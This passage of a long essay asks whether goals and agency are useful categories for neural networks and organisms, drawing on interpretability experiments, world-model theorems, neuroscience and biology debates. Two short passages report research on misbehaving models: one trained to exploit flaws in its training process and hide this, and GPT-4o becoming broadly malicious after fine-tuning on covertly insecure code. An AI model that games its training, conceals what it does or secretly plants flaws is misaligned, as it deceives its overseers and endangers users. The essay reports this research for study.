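Probes can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. To test this, Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a different input. They moved the goal or the model's starting position so that the best move changed, then copied activations from one version of the grid to the other. They tested three layers, and patching any one of them alone changed the model's move in none of 456 runs. Patching every layer at once did change it. The move stayed the same in all 144 control runs, where patching should not have changed it.

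Replacing the activations for the map in every layer is close to showing the model a different map. The result confirms that the model acts on the map's contents, but it doesn't isolate a state that could be adjusted on its own to change the model's behavior. The result also concerns only the position of the goal square. The instruction to go there stayed the same, and if the instruction had been to avoid that square, its position would have mattered just as much.

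Researchers had found something more like an adjustable goal in an earlier, smaller network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese placed near the top right corner of a maze. Eleven of its channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze, tracked where the cheese was. The researchers could partly control where the mouse went by editing those channels. But when they copied in activations from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse mostly went to the top right, where the cheese had been in training.

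This network therefore meets the standard of control but only partly meets the standard of generality. The mouse's behaviour left open whether a mouse that only sometimes reaches the cheese has one goal or two, but the edits suggest two influences, the cheese and the corner, whose strength depended on the maze.

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported similar edits to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Nobody had built a planning procedure into the network, but simple probes could decode the directions in which it was going to move and push the boxes, and editing those internal plans changed what it did. This is good evidence that the network plans. But a plan is a route to an outcome, and the result doesn't show whether the network represents the outcome itself or only ways of playing that training rewarded.

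The clearest example of a goal inside a language model is a very short-term one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before the model started the second line, its activations included candidates for the last word, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The activations therefore represented an outcome several words away and affected which words the model wrote to reach it.

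The same paper examines a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its own training process and to conceal this. Some of the internal features involved were part of the model's representation of the assistant character it plays. A goal attached to that character could influence many different conversations, as generality requires. But the researchers had trained the goal into the model and knew what to look for. Finding an unknown goal is harder, because someone has to think of it before they can train a probe for it or recognise it among thousands of features.

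### What a general agent must contain

Another approach is to prove what a capable agent must contain, whatever its design. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently general agent are enough to recover a world model, meaning the probability that each action leads from one state of the environment to another.

In the proof, we offer the agent bets. The mouse on the ice from earlier moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75. We ask an agent in its place to try moving right 100 times from the middle square, and to achieve either at most r successes or more than r. Its first action shows which result it is aiming for. It can't affect how slippery the ice is, so it should aim for the more likely result. As we raise r from 0, a perfect agent switches to "at most r" when r reaches 75, so we can infer that the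 probability is about 0.75.

Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let n be the number of stages in the longest goals the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered one is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.065. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state completely and chooses without randomness.

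The result depends on goals that take many steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only has to get the next step right needs no such model, because it can know which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work. They also tested the method for recovering probabilities in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

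*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half. At one half, an agent could pass without knowing anything by tossing a coin between two opposite bets, because it would win half the time, which is always at least half as often as the best agent. Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Richens and Everitt with a related 2024 proof that an agent which does well under many changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

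It is less certain how many real systems these theorems cover. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that no agent is competent at everything in a world much larger than itself, and that a model inferred from the behaviour of an agent with patchy skills can be inaccurate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has many meanings, and that even a plain policy can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues use a modest definition. They prove that the policy encodes the probabilities, and they say explicitly that the agent need not use them to plan. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to describing internal structure, using similar bets to prove that an agent's memory must distinguish between pasts that call for different predictions.

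#### Whether the theorems find goals

Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't reveal an agent's goals, because the agent receives them as instructions. They compare their result with planning, which derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their theorem derives the world model from a policy and a goal. It avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity by assuming that the agent is good at doing what we ask.

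The theorem implies that an agent that can carry out many different instructions must know things about the world that don't depend on the current instruction. For such agents, the distinction between what they know and what they are pursuing is more than a convenient way to describe them, because the knowledge remains useful when the instruction changes. But the theorem doesn't show that the two are in separate parts of the system, and it doesn't predict what the agent would do without instructions. It also doesn't apply to a mouse that only ever looks for cheese, or to the CoinRun character that always ran to the right.

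### Goals in brains

Neuroscientists have spent decades looking for mental categories in the brain, and have often argued backwards from activity to thought. If a region that is usually active when people expect a reward lights up in a new experiment, it is tempting to conclude that these people were expecting a reward. Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference in 2006 and used Bayes' theorem to show how weak it can be:

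P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) P(process) / [ P(activity | process) P(process) + P(activity | no process) P(no process) ]

Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of tasks that involve expecting a reward and 40% of other tasks, and both kinds of task are equally common. Observing activity there raises the probability of reward expectation from 50% to only 67%. Activity is strong evidence of reward expectation only if the region is rarely active in other tasks, and many regions are active in many kinds of task.

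The same arithmetic applies to probes. Suppose one network in ten is goal-directed, and a classifier is right 70% of the time both for networks that are goal-directed and for those that aren't. When it labels a network goal-directed, the label has only a 21% chance of being correct.

A brain region contributes to several mental processes, and a mental process draws on several regions. Researchers can respond by looking for finer patterns of activity or by revising the list of mental processes, which neuroscientists call a cognitive ontology. Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued in 2005 that a region's label should describe what it contributes to all the tasks that activate it, even if no everyday word describes that contribution. If "goal" turned out to be a bad label for anything in the brain, researchers taking this approach would replace it with whatever label predicted the activity better.

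Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) found a possible counterpart to goals in the brains of mice. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, they trained mice to visit a series of goal locations in order, with new locations in each task. Most neurons in the medial frontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, responded to the mouse's progress towards its next goal. A neuron might fire halfway there, for example, whether the goal was near or far. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the mice didn't need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it, and that researchers who look for specific goals inside AI systems may therefore be looking in vain.

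The study supports only part of this. The neurons tracked progress towards a goal, which is a different category from the goal itself, and this tracking carried over from one task to the next. But some of the same neurons also fired at a fixed lag after a particular step in the sequence, and together they encoded the steps still to come. This information about where the mouse was going next was spread across neurons, so a search for a single neuron representing the goal would have missed it. To show that these cells direct the mouse, researchers would have to change the cells' activity and see whether the mouse went somewhere else.

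#### Different mechanisms, different surroundings

Rajcic and Søgaard also raise two general objections to looking for goals inside systems. One is multiple realisability, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. A mechanical thermostat stores its target as the position of a dial, and a digital one stores it as a number in memory, so no single probe would find both. This counts against a universal goal detector, but an engineer can still find the target in either thermostat and change it. Multiple realisability is a more serious problem for "agent" as a natural kind, since a discovery about how one agent stores its goals might not apply to another.

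The other objection is that a goal may depend partly on the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A perfect scan of its brain would find "yellow" and not "cheese". Whether we should say it wants cheese depends on what else in its world is yellow, and on whether we care about its past or its future. In a maze where only cheese is yellow, "it wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" predict the same behaviour. If someone adds a lemon, the description based on the brain scan predicts better.

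## Whether agency explains more than mechanism in biology

Biologists explain an organism mechanistically by dividing it into parts, disturbing some of them and working out how the parts interact to produce its behaviour. They can often change the parts one at a time, so they have long asked what a goal adds to the explanation once they understand the parts. For much of the twentieth century, most thought that mechanism and natural selection together were enough to explain organisms. In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman quote the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who wrote in 1961 that an individual's purposive action, insofar as it depends on the individual's genetic code, is no more purposive than the actions of a programmed computer.

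Other biologists and philosophers now hold that organisms really are agents. *Is Life Just Different?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh define agency as a living system's capacity to help maintain itself by regulating its own structures and activities in response to its conditions. They argue that the concept of agency fills gaps left by gene-centred explanations. If they are right, treating organisms as agents should lead to findings that a purely mechanistic biologist would miss.

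The dispute is hard to follow because "agent" has several meanings. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes four, which Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, describes as a range. At the minimal end, an agent is anything whose action has an internal source, and at the other end, its action must express a prior mental intention. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is an agent in the minimal sense, but only people and perhaps a few other animals meet the strictest definition. Okasha also distinguishes biologists who use the word to say what sets organisms apart from genes and organs from those who find it a useful shortcut for understanding evolved behaviour.

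Okasha told Quanta Magazine that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions. For example, small aquatic animals called bryozoans grow defensive spines when they detect chemicals from sea slugs. Biologists have known since the 1960s that natural selection can favour such flexibility. Calling the bryozoan an agent therefore has to explain something that plasticity and natural selection don't already explain.

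### Organisms and tissues with goals

Walsh's *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015) argues that whole organisms pursue goals in their surroundings, and that we can't fully understand them as collections of genes or traits. Cases in which an animal tries eating a new plant support this view. No gene specifies that plant, but the new diet can change which traits natural selection favours in later generations, so the animal's choice helps to direct its species' evolution.

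But evolutionary theory already covers this case under the name "behavioural drive", and a related idea goes back to the nineteenth century. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a sympathetic review of Walsh's book, praises his picture as intuitive, consistent with existing research and a useful corrective for people who think biology is only about genes. These are real merits, but a picture can have them without leading to a new result.

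Michael Levin, a developmental biologist, makes a bolder claim that is easier to test. *Looking for keys in model organisms* describes his laboratory's view that the systems that shape a body are cognitive agents. According to *Counting with Cilia*, Levin thinks DNA sets up a process that keeps reducing the difference between the body's present shape and a correct one, much as a thermostat does with temperature. On this view, DNA doesn't encode a list of steps for building a body. Much of his evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a thin slice.

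#### A worm with two heads

*Planarian regeneration in space* describes an experiment in which researchers cut the heads and tails off planarians and immediately sent them to the International Space Station for five weeks, while a control group stayed on Earth in spring water. Nobody handled the worms in orbit. One of the 15 space worms grew a head at each end. After its return, the researchers cut off both heads and left the headless body in plain water, where it grew two heads again.

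Critics suspected that the first result was chance. The laboratory replied in *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* that they would need evidence of a natural rate of about 1 in 15. That is a higher rate than they need. If one cut worm in 100 naturally grew two heads, a group of 15 would include at least one such worm about 14% of the time. At one in 1,000, the figure would be 1.5%. The laboratory's better argument is that two-headed worms were extremely rare among the many thousands of worms of this species it recorded over 17 years. Even so, the persistence result comes from a single animal, and the flight changed gravity and the magnetic field together, so the experiment can't show what caused the second head.

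Chemical experiments make the cause clearer. Planarian cells exchange electrical signals and small molecules through channels called gap junctions. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes how Oviedo and colleagues briefly blocked these channels with a drug and got two-headed worms. When they cut these worms again in water, long after the drug had left the tissues, the worms still grew two heads. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that after a similar treatment, some fragments of a different species grew heads shaped like those of other planarian species. The drug was undetectable after a few hours of washing and did not alter the worms' genetic sequences.

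The researchers observed that a temporary disturbance can change which body parts a worm regrows without changing its DNA, and that the change can last through later cuts. Explaining this in terms of a goal adds the claims that the tissue stores a target anatomy, separate from the machinery that builds it, and that the treatment changed this target. This would explain why the worm grows two heads again when cut in plain water.

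However, nobody has yet found the target. A normal-looking piece cut from the trunk of a two-headed worm will grow two heads, while a similar piece of an ordinary worm will grow one. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, a review from Levin's laboratory, lists what distinguishes the two pieces as an open question. The difference could lie in gene activity, the packaging of the DNA or the pattern of voltages. Until someone finds out, "target" is mostly a name for this unknown difference, whereas a thermostat's target is a known setting on its dial.

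The goal description also doesn't predict when a change will last. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* reports that six two-headed microscopic flatworms produced no two-headed descendants over dozens of divisions. One could say that the target stayed the same in these worms and changed in the planarians, but only after seeing the results.

Levin and his collaborators used a mechanistic model to predict how many worms would regrow abnormally. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof et al., 2019) models how worms transport morphogens, chemicals whose concentrations influence what cells become. The model predicts the share of abnormal worms after different treatments and for pieces from different parts of the body. It also correctly predicted the results of new kinds of cut before the researchers tested them. These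 predictions come from the movement of chemicals, though the idea of a target may have helped to inspire the research.

### Guidance from a larger structure

Levin places the goal inside the tissue. Babcock and McShea argue instead, in *Agency as Internal Control*, that goal-directed behaviour usually gets its direction from a larger structure surrounding the thing that moves, which they call a field. Their standard example is a sunflower turning to follow the sun, with sunlight as the field.

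On this account, goal-directedness has two signs, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is a tendency to return to a path after being knocked off it. Plasticity, in a different sense from Okasha's, is a tendency to find that path from many starting points. A dung beetle shows both when it leaves a dung pile with a ball of dung that other beetles might steal. It keeps its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand, and it gets away from the pile wherever it starts. The beetle steers by polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view upwards, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

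Babcock and McShea conclude that the light guides the beetle, since nothing in its brain could supply fresh information about where to go after each stumble. But the light doesn't supply all the guidance, because the beetle could use the same sky to walk towards the pile. It must also store which direction leads away, and Babcock and McShea themselves mention neurons whose activity matches "celestial snapshots". The shield experiment shows that the beetle needs the light, but a mechanist could explain this just as well by saying that the beetle uses the sky as a compass.

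They treat growing embryos in the same way. Chemical gradients much larger than any one cell influence how cells move and change type, and correct a cell that goes astray. Genes help to produce the chemicals but, on this account, don't guide the cells, because a gene inside one cell contains no information about what the whole embryo needs. In the planarian, the theory implies that a pattern spread across the worm would direct the cells, and no single cell would need the goal of building a head. This fits well with Pietak and colleagues' model.

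A system can have a goal without being an agent. When a current drags a swimmer out to sea, the swimmer is goal-directed but not acting as an agent, because the guidance comes from outside. Someone who swims out to escape noisy children is acting as an agent, because their own wants guide them. Babcock and McShea think of these wants as large patterns of brain activity that direct smaller motor centres within them. Agency increases with the number and depth of these nested layers, so a bacterium has a little and a mammal has much more.

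Babcock and McShea accept that, by this standard, a rock falling down a well is also minimally goal-directed, with gravity as its field. They also concede that their theory doesn't predict whether a given thing will behave in a goal-directed way when it enters a field. That depends on the mechanisms inside it, so most of the prediction has to come from studying those mechanisms.

### DiFrisco and Gawne's objections

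In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025, *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*) argue that agency is a concept "without a research program". They examine three features that its defenders attribute to organisms, beginning with goal-directedness. Organisms tend to die from many different starting points, and to remain close to the ground, but biologists learn nothing by calling either outcome a goal. An outcome is therefore not a goal just because organisms reach it from different starting points (plasticity) or return to it after a disturbance (persistence). In their view, outside psychology, we can identify goals only by appealing to natural selection. For example, males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males kept away from females live longer. This behavior looks self-destructive, and biologists have to count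 offspring to find out whether it is adaptive.

DiFrisco and Gawne challenge defenders of agency to find goals that differ from the ones natural selection would produce and that lead to different predictions. The two-headed worm might be such a case, since its ancestors were presumably not selected for having two heads. But DiFrisco and Gawne explain similar cases as evolved mechanisms misfiring in unusual conditions. Some insects, for example, lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking the bonnets for water, and saying that the insects have adopted a new goal explains nothing further. The same could be true of a worm whose gap junctions someone has blocked.

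Sultan and her co-authors argue that biology needs non-mechanistic explanations because the same parts behave differently in different contexts, and because the whole organism influences its parts. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that biologists can include more of the context in the mechanism. For instance, a nerve cell's voltage opens and closes channels in its membrane, and those channels in turn alter the voltage. Biologists understand in detail how the whole cell affects its parts here, without treating voltage as an agent. Knowing the signals between cells might also let them predict when a wound will fail to heal, which they can't do from the claim that wounds heal because the body pursues healing.

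DiFrisco and Gawne consider the last feature, self-determination, perhaps the most central, but find it unclear what the word means for an organism without a mind. To test whether a whole organism causes something, an experimenter would have to disturb the whole without disturbing any part, which is impossible. Switching between behaviours doesn't show that an organism chooses, either. The gut bacterium *E. coli* starts to digest lactose when glucose is scarce, because proteins that detect the two sugars control a group of genes. If this is a choice, it is hard to see why some chemical mixtures that switch between patterns don't make choices too.

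This is a strong argument against treating agency as an extra cause, but some of the people it criticizes deny doing so. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that an organism's agency results from physical processes and involves no conscious desire, and that its existence is a testable hypothesis.

#### Agency as something to explain

In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error. Ball treats agency as a phenomenon that mechanisms produce, like photosynthesis or the melting of ice. Biologists still use the word "photosynthesis" even though they can describe each of its chemical steps. Natural selection also leaves much unexplained. It explains why hares run from foxes, but not when a particular hare turns left, which depends on the ground, the hare's tiredness and what it has learned.

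Ball is right that an account of why a capacity evolved doesn't explain how it works. But the mechanisms of the hare's brain would explain that, and DiFrisco and Gawne welcome mechanisms. Biologists keep photosynthesis as a category partly because what they learn about it in one plant usually applies to others. For the comparison with agency to hold, what they learn about agency in one organism should usually apply to others too. Ball hopes for a general theory of how organisms set goals and resolve conflicts between them, as do the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter, but according to Quanta Magazine, nothing like it really exists yet.

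### Useful without being literally true

Some of DiFrisco and Gawne's opponents don't claim that agency is an additional thing in the world. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) distinguish whether a system is a candidate for having goals from whether describing goals helps to explain it. They count a system as a candidate if it could still maintain itself and reproduce after being moved to a random place within its normal environment. Bee colonies, most organisms and many cells pass this test. A gene fails because a cell can copy it only if it is in the right place on a longer piece of DNA, and a skin graft fails unless it gets a blood supply.

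Most tissues therefore fail the test, which counts against extending Levin's claim to tissues in general. Bourrat and Barron note that grafting works unusually well in planarians. But a piece of planarian that can regrow the whole animal is almost an organism already, so it is a poor guide to human skin or liver. Bourrat and Barron acknowledge that the test has a weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as the normal environment.

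Goal descriptions can be useful even for systems that fail the test. "The heart is for pumping blood" summarizes a great deal of detail, and asking what a structure is for often suggests experiments. Such descriptions can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees served their queen, so they overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

Desmond and Huneman hold that biologists can't do without agency, even though it isn't a cause in nature. They contrast this view with two more familiar ones. On the first, "the stag wants a mate" is shorthand for a longer account of natural selection, so biologists could drop it. On the second, which they attribute to Walsh, the stag's purpose is part of the world and no other explanation can replace it. Desmond and Huneman take their own view from Immanuel Kant, and argue that we can't avoid seeing organisms as agents because we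 are rational agents ourselves.

Dennett granted that his Martians could predict people without using beliefs and desires, but he thought they would miss a pattern that is objectively there. Desmond and Huneman instead trace agency to the observer's own rationality. They think a faster computer wouldn't remove our need to see agency, because that need doesn't come from limited computing power. But if people see agency in organisms whatever the evidence, their seeing it is no evidence that it is there. DiFrisco and Gawne cite experiments in which people judged statements such as "the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from UV light". Some people who rejected such statements when they had time to think accepted them when they had about three seconds. People can evidently learn to resist seeing purpose in the atmosphere. Desmond and Huneman would have to show that biologists couldn't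 also resist seeing it in a stag and still explain everything they now explain.

### What a decisive case would look like

In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda requires a scientific account of agency to show that agency has a place among causes and that explanations need it. An experiment on planarians could test both. Researchers would identify a physical state, such as a pattern of voltages, that they believe stores the target anatomy. They would edit that state in some worms, cut both the edited and unedited worms, and predict from the state alone how many heads each piece will grow. They would then record what the best mechanistic model predicts will happen when they block the usual route to that anatomy in a way the species has probably never encountered, and then block it.

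If the planarian pieces reached the predicted anatomy by a new route when the mechanistic model had predicted failure, researchers would have learned something from the goal that they had not learned from the parts. They would probably find the mechanism of the new route later, but the prediction based on the goal would still have been the correct one. If the pieces failed just where the mechanistic model predicted, the goal would be only a convenient summary of the mechanism. A single success might be peculiar to planarians, so the case for agency as a general category would be much stronger if the same method also predicted which obstacles a tadpole could overcome while growing into a frog. None of the planarian experiments described here compared the two kinds of prediction.

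## Other ways to divide up intelligence

Biologists who give up goals can use mechanistic explanations instead, but nobody has a complete one for a person, a company or a large neural network. Replacing agents, goals and capabilities for such systems therefore requires other categories that are simple enough to use. Some proposals split the agent into parts, some start with something that isn't an agent, and some start with a group. A proposal that never leads to a different prediction is a new vocabulary rather than a real rival.

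### Splitting the agent

One way to divide an agent is into its goals, its situational awareness (what it knows about its circumstances), its planning capacity and its implementation capacity (whatever it uses to carry out a plan). A mouse that wants cheese, knows the maze, chooses a route and runs along it has all four. Different systems can also supply different parts. A career coach plans for a client who has the other three. A board of directors gives a company both knowledge and plans. A doctor whose patient is in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which is whatever the patient would have wanted. AI systems could take over any of these roles, with software called scaffolding passing information between the parts.

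A goal is then a component, such as a written instruction, that a user can swap without changing the planner. Suppose a very good planner serves thousands of people whose aims conflict. If powerful planning brings goals with it, the plans should all lean slightly towards the same aim of the planner's own, but they needn't if planning and goals are separable.

The main objection is that even if a strong general planner without goals is possible, developers may be unable to train one. People can plan for ends they don't share, as when a householder works out how a burglar would get in. But the householder does this to keep burglars out, so the example doesn't show that a planner can do without goals of its own. The parts may also be harder to mix than the scheme suggests, because which facts are worth knowing depends on the goal, and some of the best plans are plans to find out more.

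A milder revision keeps the agent whole but grades it on six traits:

- self-awareness, or understanding that one is part of the world and affects it
- planning, or considering many possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism, or choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale, or sensitivity to distant and long-term effects
- coherence, or being united behind a single plan
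- flexibility, or changing the plan when circumstances change

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigator is slightly consequentialist, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. A system can score high on one trait and low on another, so there may be no single answer to how much of an agent it is.

On this account, goals consist of the system's own concepts, which may not extend to extreme cases. For example, someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives. An agent that cares only about maximising the probability of having coffee would do this. Most people would never consider it, even if money didn't matter, because they don't think about getting coffee that way. The two descriptions lead to the same predictions in ordinary situations, but to different predictions about what a powerful system would do with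 unusual options.

The account gives no way to compute a score, and consequentialism brings back the problem of finding out what a system values. One reply is that a system only has to represent in some form how good its choices are, without storing an explicit objective. This requirement is weaker, but researchers would still have to find and interpret that representation.

#### Many drives in place of one goal

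Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, replaces the single goal with many influences on decisions, called "shards", each active only in some contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The person's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough such events, the person has a "friendship shard" that favours similar decisions in similar situations. *shard theory is it true for humans* recounts another of Pope and Turner's examples, in which a baby who likes juice gradually learns to grab the pouch, move around to find it, and work out where it might be.

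The choice between one goal and many matters most for systems more capable than people. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asks whether superhuman AI will ruthlessly optimise one coherent utility function or have something more like a mishmash of context-dependent desires. A system of shards may make different trade-offs when only its surroundings change, while a system with one goal should make the same trade-offs wherever the same outcomes are at stake. Evidence on the coherence of AI systems' errors therefore bears directly on shard theory. The maze-solving network whose mouse was drawn to both the cheese and the corner fits the theory well.

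Shard theory predicts which shards a system will have, based on the rewards it received and the situations in which it received them. A single utility function that takes context into account could always represent the same shards, but the function alone would not make this prediction.

Pope and Turner hold that the genome sets up only crude reward circuits and that experience builds values from there. The strongest objection is that twin studies suggest differences in people's biases and preferences are partly genetic. Defenders reply that genes could affect how the brain learns, for instance through the wiring or size of a region, without specifying any value. This is plausible, but it makes the theory compatible with most findings about heredity. Nobody has defined a shard mathematically either, so researchers can't yet count the shards in a network or check whether one has changed.

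### Starting without an agent

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation without separating the agent from its environment. An optimising system, in Flint's sense, tends to move from a wide range of starting states to a much smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. This target set is what the agent ontology calls a goal, but it belongs to the whole system. For example, a thermostat, heater and room together tend towards 20 degrees, and the thermostat alone does not have that goal.

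The difference shows when someone moves part of the system, such as taking the mouse out of its maze and putting it in a new building. If the mouse is an agent that wants cheese, we should expect it to look for cheese there. If the tendency to look for cheese belongs to the mouse and its maze together, we have no reason to expect this until we have studied the mouse in the building.

Flint's definition is broad enough to include a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and, apparently, a black hole, which draws in matter from every side and is very hard to disturb. Flint accepts simple cases like the marble and distinguishes systems by further properties, including whether a small change would redirect the system to a different target. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature a heated room settles at, but no comparable change would redirect a black hole. This seems the right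 distinction, but it reintroduces something very like a goal, namely a small part of the system that determines where the rest ends up.

#### Services and resources

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services. A service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stops. Drexler has since described AI more broadly as a resource that people can apply to many purposes, so a goal is a task that somebody orders.

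Drexler predicts that services could automate nearly all research and engineering, including the development of better AI, without anyone building a single system that pursues long-term aims. Someone who thinks in terms of agents would expect that much general competence to belong to an agent. The usual objection is that systems that decide for themselves what to do next will outcompete services that wait for orders. Drexler answers that planning can also be a service, with people choosing among the plans it proposes. This should work well for building a bridge, where the important decisions are few and slow. It looks less convincing for trading shares or defending a computer network, where the harm from waiting for a person can outweigh the benefit of their judgment.

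#### Characters and the model that plays them

A language model trained only to continue text can write convincingly as a saint, a swindler or a chess player. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer known as Janus, concludes that the model is best understood as a simulator and that any goals belong to the characters it simulates. The same network can produce characters with opposite goals, so it may not make sense to ask what the network itself wants.

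This view suggests that training a model to do one bad thing could have wide effects, because the training may select a character who does many bad things. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in *Emergent Misalignment*, when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of code in which the assistant had inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for the flaws for a computer security class. The code contained flaws in both cases, so the flaws alone can't explain the difference. A change of character can, because only a malicious assistant would hide the flaws, while a helpful one might write them on request for a class. Someone who thought the model had gained only the goal of writing insecure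 code would not have expected its other answers to change.

Later work looked for these characters inside models. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of several language models as they played hundreds of characters. The main difference between characters was roughly how close each was to the usual helpful assistant. Pushing the activity away from the assistant along this dimension made the models more likely to take on other identities.

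The most serious objection is that developers now reward models for completing tasks as well as training them to continue text. These rewards could give a network aims that belong to no character, much as the CoinRun network learned to run to the right. Defenders reply that such training starts with the characters the model can already play and mostly selects and refines one of them. Nobody knows how long this will remain true as the training gets longer. The view also keeps much of the agent ontology, because people still predict a character's behavior by asking what it wants.

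#### Expected states in place of goals

Active inference, the theory of behaviour that Karl Friston and others developed from the free-energy principle, replaces goals with expectations. A mouse doesn't want to be fed, on this theory. It expects to be fed, and it acts to make its observations match what it expects. In the usual formulation, it chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. If the mouse can always tell which outcome has occurred, this is

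G = Σ q(o) ln [ q(o) / p(o) ]

where q(o) is the probability of outcome o under the plan, p(o) is the probability the mouse expects in general, and the sum runs over all outcomes.

Suppose the mouse expects to be fed 90% of the time and can choose between two doors. One door always has food behind it, which gives G = ln(1/0.9) = 0.105. The other has food 90% of the time, which matches the expectation exactly and gives G = 0. The mouse should therefore choose the less reliable door, whereas a mouse that simply wanted food would choose the reliable one.

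The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. A creature that avoids unexpected observations should apparently find a dark room and stay there, where nothing surprising happens. Friston and others reply that real animals don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so staying in one would surprise them. This answers the objection, but it replaces preferences with expectations, and an observer can choose the expectations just as freely. If we say the mouse expects food 99.9% of the time, the reliable door scores 0.001 and the other scores 0.37, so the two theories agree again.

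Some supporters make the stronger claim that anything that keeps its boundary (its Markov blanket) intact must also observe and learn about its surroundings. Sceptics point out that bacteria in a perfectly uniform environment would probably evolve to lose any machinery for learning, and would still maintain and reproduce themselves.

### Starting from the group

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, the goals involved belong to the people who wrote the text, built the model and use it, not to the model itself.

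Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, has long contrasted passing on what others know with finding things out by exploring, as children do. If models only pass on what others know, they should be good at recombining human knowledge and bad at learning how an unfamiliar world works by acting in it. GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules and goals players must discover for themselves, counts against this prediction. A defender could reply that a library's catalogue can also become very sophisticated, and that comparing models to libraries is mainly about their effects on societies. The comparison can still be a guide to those effects, but it now looks incomplete as an account of what a model connected to tools can do.

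#### Agency in the whole system

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, treat the basic unit as a system of people, language models, tools and their surroundings, all of which affect each other. They build on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, and require a system to generate actions that serve an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A system can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. They rate a thermostat as merely reactive, with no model of outcomes and no adaptation. A language model on its own maintains a state during a session and adapts to the context, but represents only correlations between prompts and responses. An autonomous car represents the effects of its steering and braking, and people can also imagine what would have happened had they acted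 differently.

Miehling and colleagues think interaction can raise these ratings, so that the whole system reasons about causes even if no model in it does. Someone who tests each model separately would then underestimate what the system can do and how dangerous it might be. A person sets the system's goal by giving it a task, and the system is free to choose only the means.

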